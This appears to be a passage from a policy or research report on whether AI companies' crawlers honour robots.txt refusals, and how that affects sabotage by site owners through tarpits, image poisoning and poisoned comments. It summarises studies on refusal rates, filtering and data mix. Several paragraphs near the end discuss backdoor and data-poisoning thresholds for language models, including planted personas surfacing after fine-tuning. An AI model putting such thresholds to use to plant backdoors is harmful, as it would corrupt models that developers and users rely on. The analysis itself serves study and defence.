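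The number of refusals is an unreliable measure of how many owners are aggrieved, because many refusals come from software companies. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech refusals, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The Polish shop platform IdoSell, for instance, keeps AI crawlers out unless the merchant changes a setting.

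Default refusals covered 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, while refusals that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. Most owners either don't mind AI training much or don't know about the setting. As with Carbonmade's artists, honouring a default refusal produces the avoidance effect but hardly any motive effect.

These lists come from Common Crawl, so they leave out sites that block its crawler. Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 that responded, 335 (4.30%) refused AI training, and 156 of these used a robots.txt file that seemed written for that site alone. Deliberate refusals are therefore more common than the lists suggest, but still rare.

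AI companies might use the high share of refusals set by default as an excuse to ignore all refusals, as advertisers did with Internet Explorer 10's Do Not Track signals. Owners who had chosen to refuse would then have a new grievance.

Some evidence suggests that publishers notice how crawlers behave. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) identifies 26 reputable news sites that had partly allowed PerplexityBot and then disallowed it completely in July 2024, a month after the press reported that the crawler was ignoring robots.txt. All 26 made the same change in the same month, so they may share an owner. They responded by tightening robots.txt, the file Perplexity was accused of ignoring, and the study doesn't report that any of them set traps.

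Compliance with a refusal signal is much harder to spot in a server log than a violation, and journalists are less likely to report it. A company that wants its compliance to reduce the motive for sabotage would therefore have to publish evidence of it.

### When only some companies obey

Suppose ten companies each run a crawler that sends a forum 1,000 requests a day, and the forum's server can handle 5,000. If four of the companies start obeying a full ban, the other six still send 6,000 requests, so the owner keeps her tarpit. If a fifth company obeys, the server can handle the remaining requests and she could take the tarpit down. The first four companies contributed as much to this as the fifth, but the tarpit stayed up while only they obeyed.

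Crawlers send very different amounts of traffic, so it matters which ones obey refusals. The owner who tried to refuse Scrapy, for example, would have gained little if Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot had obeyed perfectly. An artist who objects to training may keep using Nightshade if even one company disobeys.

Companies that ignore refusals also benefit when saboteurs take down traps, so each company may prefer to let its competitors obey first. The avoidance effect doesn't have this problem, because it protects only companies that obey. Site owners who want companies to obey should put traps only on pages that their refusals tell crawlers not to visit, because a trap that also catches obedient crawlers gives companies less reason to obey.

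Partial compliance can also look worse than it is because owners often refuse some companies and leave out others. Longpre and colleagues examined the robots.txt files of about 14,000 domains used in three open training sets. Domains that disallowed any other organisation in their comparison also disallowed OpenAI 91.5% of the time, but Meta only 52.2% of the time. They think site owners often don't know which names to list. Meta could therefore obey every rule addressed to it and still take pages from owners who wanted to refuse all AI companies.

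Some site owners name the wrong crawler. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, though Anthropic said the first two names weren't its own. Gaps like these remained in October 2026, when between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) of the sites that refused particular AI crawlers named only one company's, according to Lawenda.

### Does obedience reward threats?

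If a company starts obeying refusals after people have begun poisoning its data, others could learn that poisoning works, depending on what the company rewards. If it obeys every refusal, owners who don't poison their data get the same treatment as owners who do, so poisoning gains them nothing.

A company that ignores refusals but skips sites with traps rewards sabotage, because owners can keep its crawler away only by setting traps. Crawler operators who simply drop trapped sites, as one OSnews reader suggested they could, may therefore encourage more traps.

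The worry is more serious when saboteurs want something that no refusal signal can express. If an AI company slowed its research because of Poison Fountain, the group would have good reason to continue and others might copy it. Honouring robots.txt concedes much less, and the file is about 30 years older than Nepenthes. But a company that began to obey it a week after a well-publicised attack would still seem to have given in, whatever its reasons. The October 2026 opt-out seems less open to this reading, because Cooper describes it as following years of disputes in courts, standards bodies and public forums. Publishers can credit lawyers and negotiators for it rather than saboteurs.

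### Traps where nobody has refused

If most crawlers obeyed refusals, someone who wanted them to collect poisoned data would have a reason to remove her refusal. In the invented example, if the owners of 300 of the 600 traps behind refusals did this, an obedient developer would face 700 traps and an expected harm of $14,000. That is well above $8,000 but still below the original $20,000. As long as the number of traps doesn't grow, saboteurs would have to remove every refusal to cancel the avoidance effect completely.

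Many site owners who set traps would not want to let obedient crawlers back in. An owner with an overloaded server, for example, would be bringing back the crawlers she was trying to get rid of. Committed opponents of AI are more likely to let crawlers in, and would therefore own a growing share of the traps that obedient crawlers could still reach.

A saboteur can also post poisoned comments on other people's sites that have no refusal. Graf and colleagues tested both comments and automatically placed adverts. The adverts' main content didn't appear in the text that crawlers save, so the danger comes mostly from comment sections and other places where visitors can post text.

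### Would filtering be cheaper?

Filters can remove poison whether or not anybody has refused, so they protect against traps that honouring refusals can't avoid. In the example, a filter that prevented 80% of the harm would reduce it from $20,000 to $4,000, a bigger reduction than honouring refusals alone would achieve. Doing both would reduce it to $1,600.

Actual filters are less selective than this. In the comment experiment by Graf and colleagues, the filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that had survived text extraction, but also 92.8% of the corresponding pages with their original comments. They removed most of the poison mainly because they remove most pages. Among the pages they kept, poison was only about a quarter rarer than it would have been if they had removed both kinds of page at the same rate (5.5 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 0.76).

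A filter that checks saved pages also comes too late for some kinds of sabotage. By the time it recognises a tarpit's nonsense text, the crawler has already downloaded it, and both the developer and the aggrieved site owner have paid for the transfer. Checking robots.txt takes about one small request per site per day and prevents both costs.

Honouring refusals has its own drawback, because the developer loses the refused pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of this loss using FineWeb-Edu, an open training set of educational web pages. They removed every document from sites that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the data by 8%. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the reduced data, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge and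 reasoning, the average score was 42.5 with the full data and 42.8 with the reduced data, so removing the pages did not lower performance. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

However, excluding medical sites that refused did seem to hurt the models' medical knowledge. The models were also very small by current standards, and losing the 8% may matter more to a developer that already uses almost all the good text it can find. But if the loss is usually this small, honouring refusals doesn't have to prevent much sabotage to be worthwhile.

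Fan and colleagues also showed how much refused text survives as copies. Documents that shared a run of 50 words with *New York Times* pages made up 0.354% of the full data and 0.267% of the reduced data, where they remained mostly because other sites had republished the articles. Few people republish pages from an obscure tarpit, so honouring refusals should keep those pages out more effectively. A poisoned picture that fans like to share could be almost as hard to avoid as a newspaper article.

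### Who refuses and what remains

Refusals began to change the supply of training data in 2023. Longpre and colleagues estimated that about 1% of the text in the three training sets came from sites that refused at least one major AI company or web archive in mid-2023, and that this share had risen to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share of news text covered by refusals rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. The researchers expected crawlers that followed these refusals to collect relatively less from news sites, forums and social media, and more from online shops and organisations' websites.

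Unreliable news sites refuse AI crawlers much less often than reliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues selected 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites.

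In May 2025, about 53% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites disallowed GPTBot. If these rates apply to the 3,179 reputable and 493 misinformation sites with valid files, a GPTBot that honoured refusals could visit roughly 1,500 reputable sites and 470 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites would make up about 24% of the sites open to it, compared with 13% if no sites disallowed it.

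But misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under ClaudeBot's name, 25.6% of the misinformation sites and 24.8% of the reputable ones appeared to block the requests at the server. The study also didn't look at what any company trained on.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, did examine the contents of a training set. They first found a similar gap among 3,668 news outlets, where 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. They then compared releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset that FineWeb-Edu comes from. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

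The paper doesn't claim that refusals caused these changes. Partisan sites may instead have published more. The data also improved by one measure, as the share of FineWeb's text that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

### When the number of hostile pages matters and when their share does

Misinformation is usually meant for people and isn't a trap for AI, but the same arithmetic applies to poisoned pages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million pages include 1,000 hostile ones. Refusals remove 40% of the honest pages and 10% of the hostile ones. The developer is left with 599,400 honest pages and 900 hostile ones. There are fewer hostile pages than before, but their share has risen from 0.10% to about 0.15%. When hostile pages are rare, a short formula gives almost the same result:

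```
new share ≈ old share × (1 − hostile refusal rate) / (1 − honest refusal rate)
```

Here the share becomes 0.10% × 0.9 / 0.6, or 0.15%. The share rises if honest owners refuse more often than hostile ones. It falls if hostile owners refuse more often, and saboteurs with a grievance against crawlers may well do so.

The 40% in the example is far above the current level for the web as a whole. If refusals removed 8% of honest pages, as in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, and no hostile ones, the hostile share would rise by only about 9%, from 0.10% to 0.109%. The effect could be much larger for news.

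For backdoors, the number of hostile pages matters most, as Souly and colleagues found. The number also matters for tarpits, which waste resources regardless of how many honest pages the crawler collects elsewhere. In the example, honouring refusals reduces the number from 1,000 to 900, which would hardly hinder a backdoor attack that needs 250.

Even this small reduction depends on the developer using every page it is allowed to take. If it needs only 500,000 pages and picks them at random, it would get about 500 hostile pages from the original million, but about 750 from the 600,300 that remain after refusals are honoured. A developer with more data than it needs can therefore end up with more hostile pages by honouring refusals, unless hostile owners refuse at least as often as honest ones.

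The share matters more for a model's general quality. Under the power law that Halder and colleagues fitted, a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% would multiply the damage by 1.5 if the exponent is 1 and by 2.25 if it is 2. But the team used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so its results may not hold for shares this small.

A smaller share of poisoned data isn't always safer, either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which two existing models were trained further on 600 poisoned examples and varying numbers of clean ones. The models showed the planted persona at most 8.3% of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples, but 71.9% and 77.3% of the time with 20,000, when the poison was less than 3% of the data. This increase happened only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poison, and general instruction data had almost no such effect. The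 experiments didn't test initial training on web pages, but they mean that developers can't always rely on dilution.

Losing refused pages might also increase the damage that each hostile page does. The obedient model that Fan and colleagues trained was worse at resisting false claims written to deceive language models, and they suspect that newspaper articles help models resist such claims. They tested the model with misleading questions rather than poisoned training data, so the link to sabotage is a guess.

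Developers can offset much of the change in the mix. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust how often they sample different kinds of site. In the example, a developer that used 200,000 trusted pages three times each would reduce the hostile share to about 0.09%, which is lower than before anyone refused. It wouldn't need to identify any hostile pages to do this. A model probably learns less from repeated pages than from new ones, so licences would be better where publishers offer them. For example, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while disallowing those of other AI companies.
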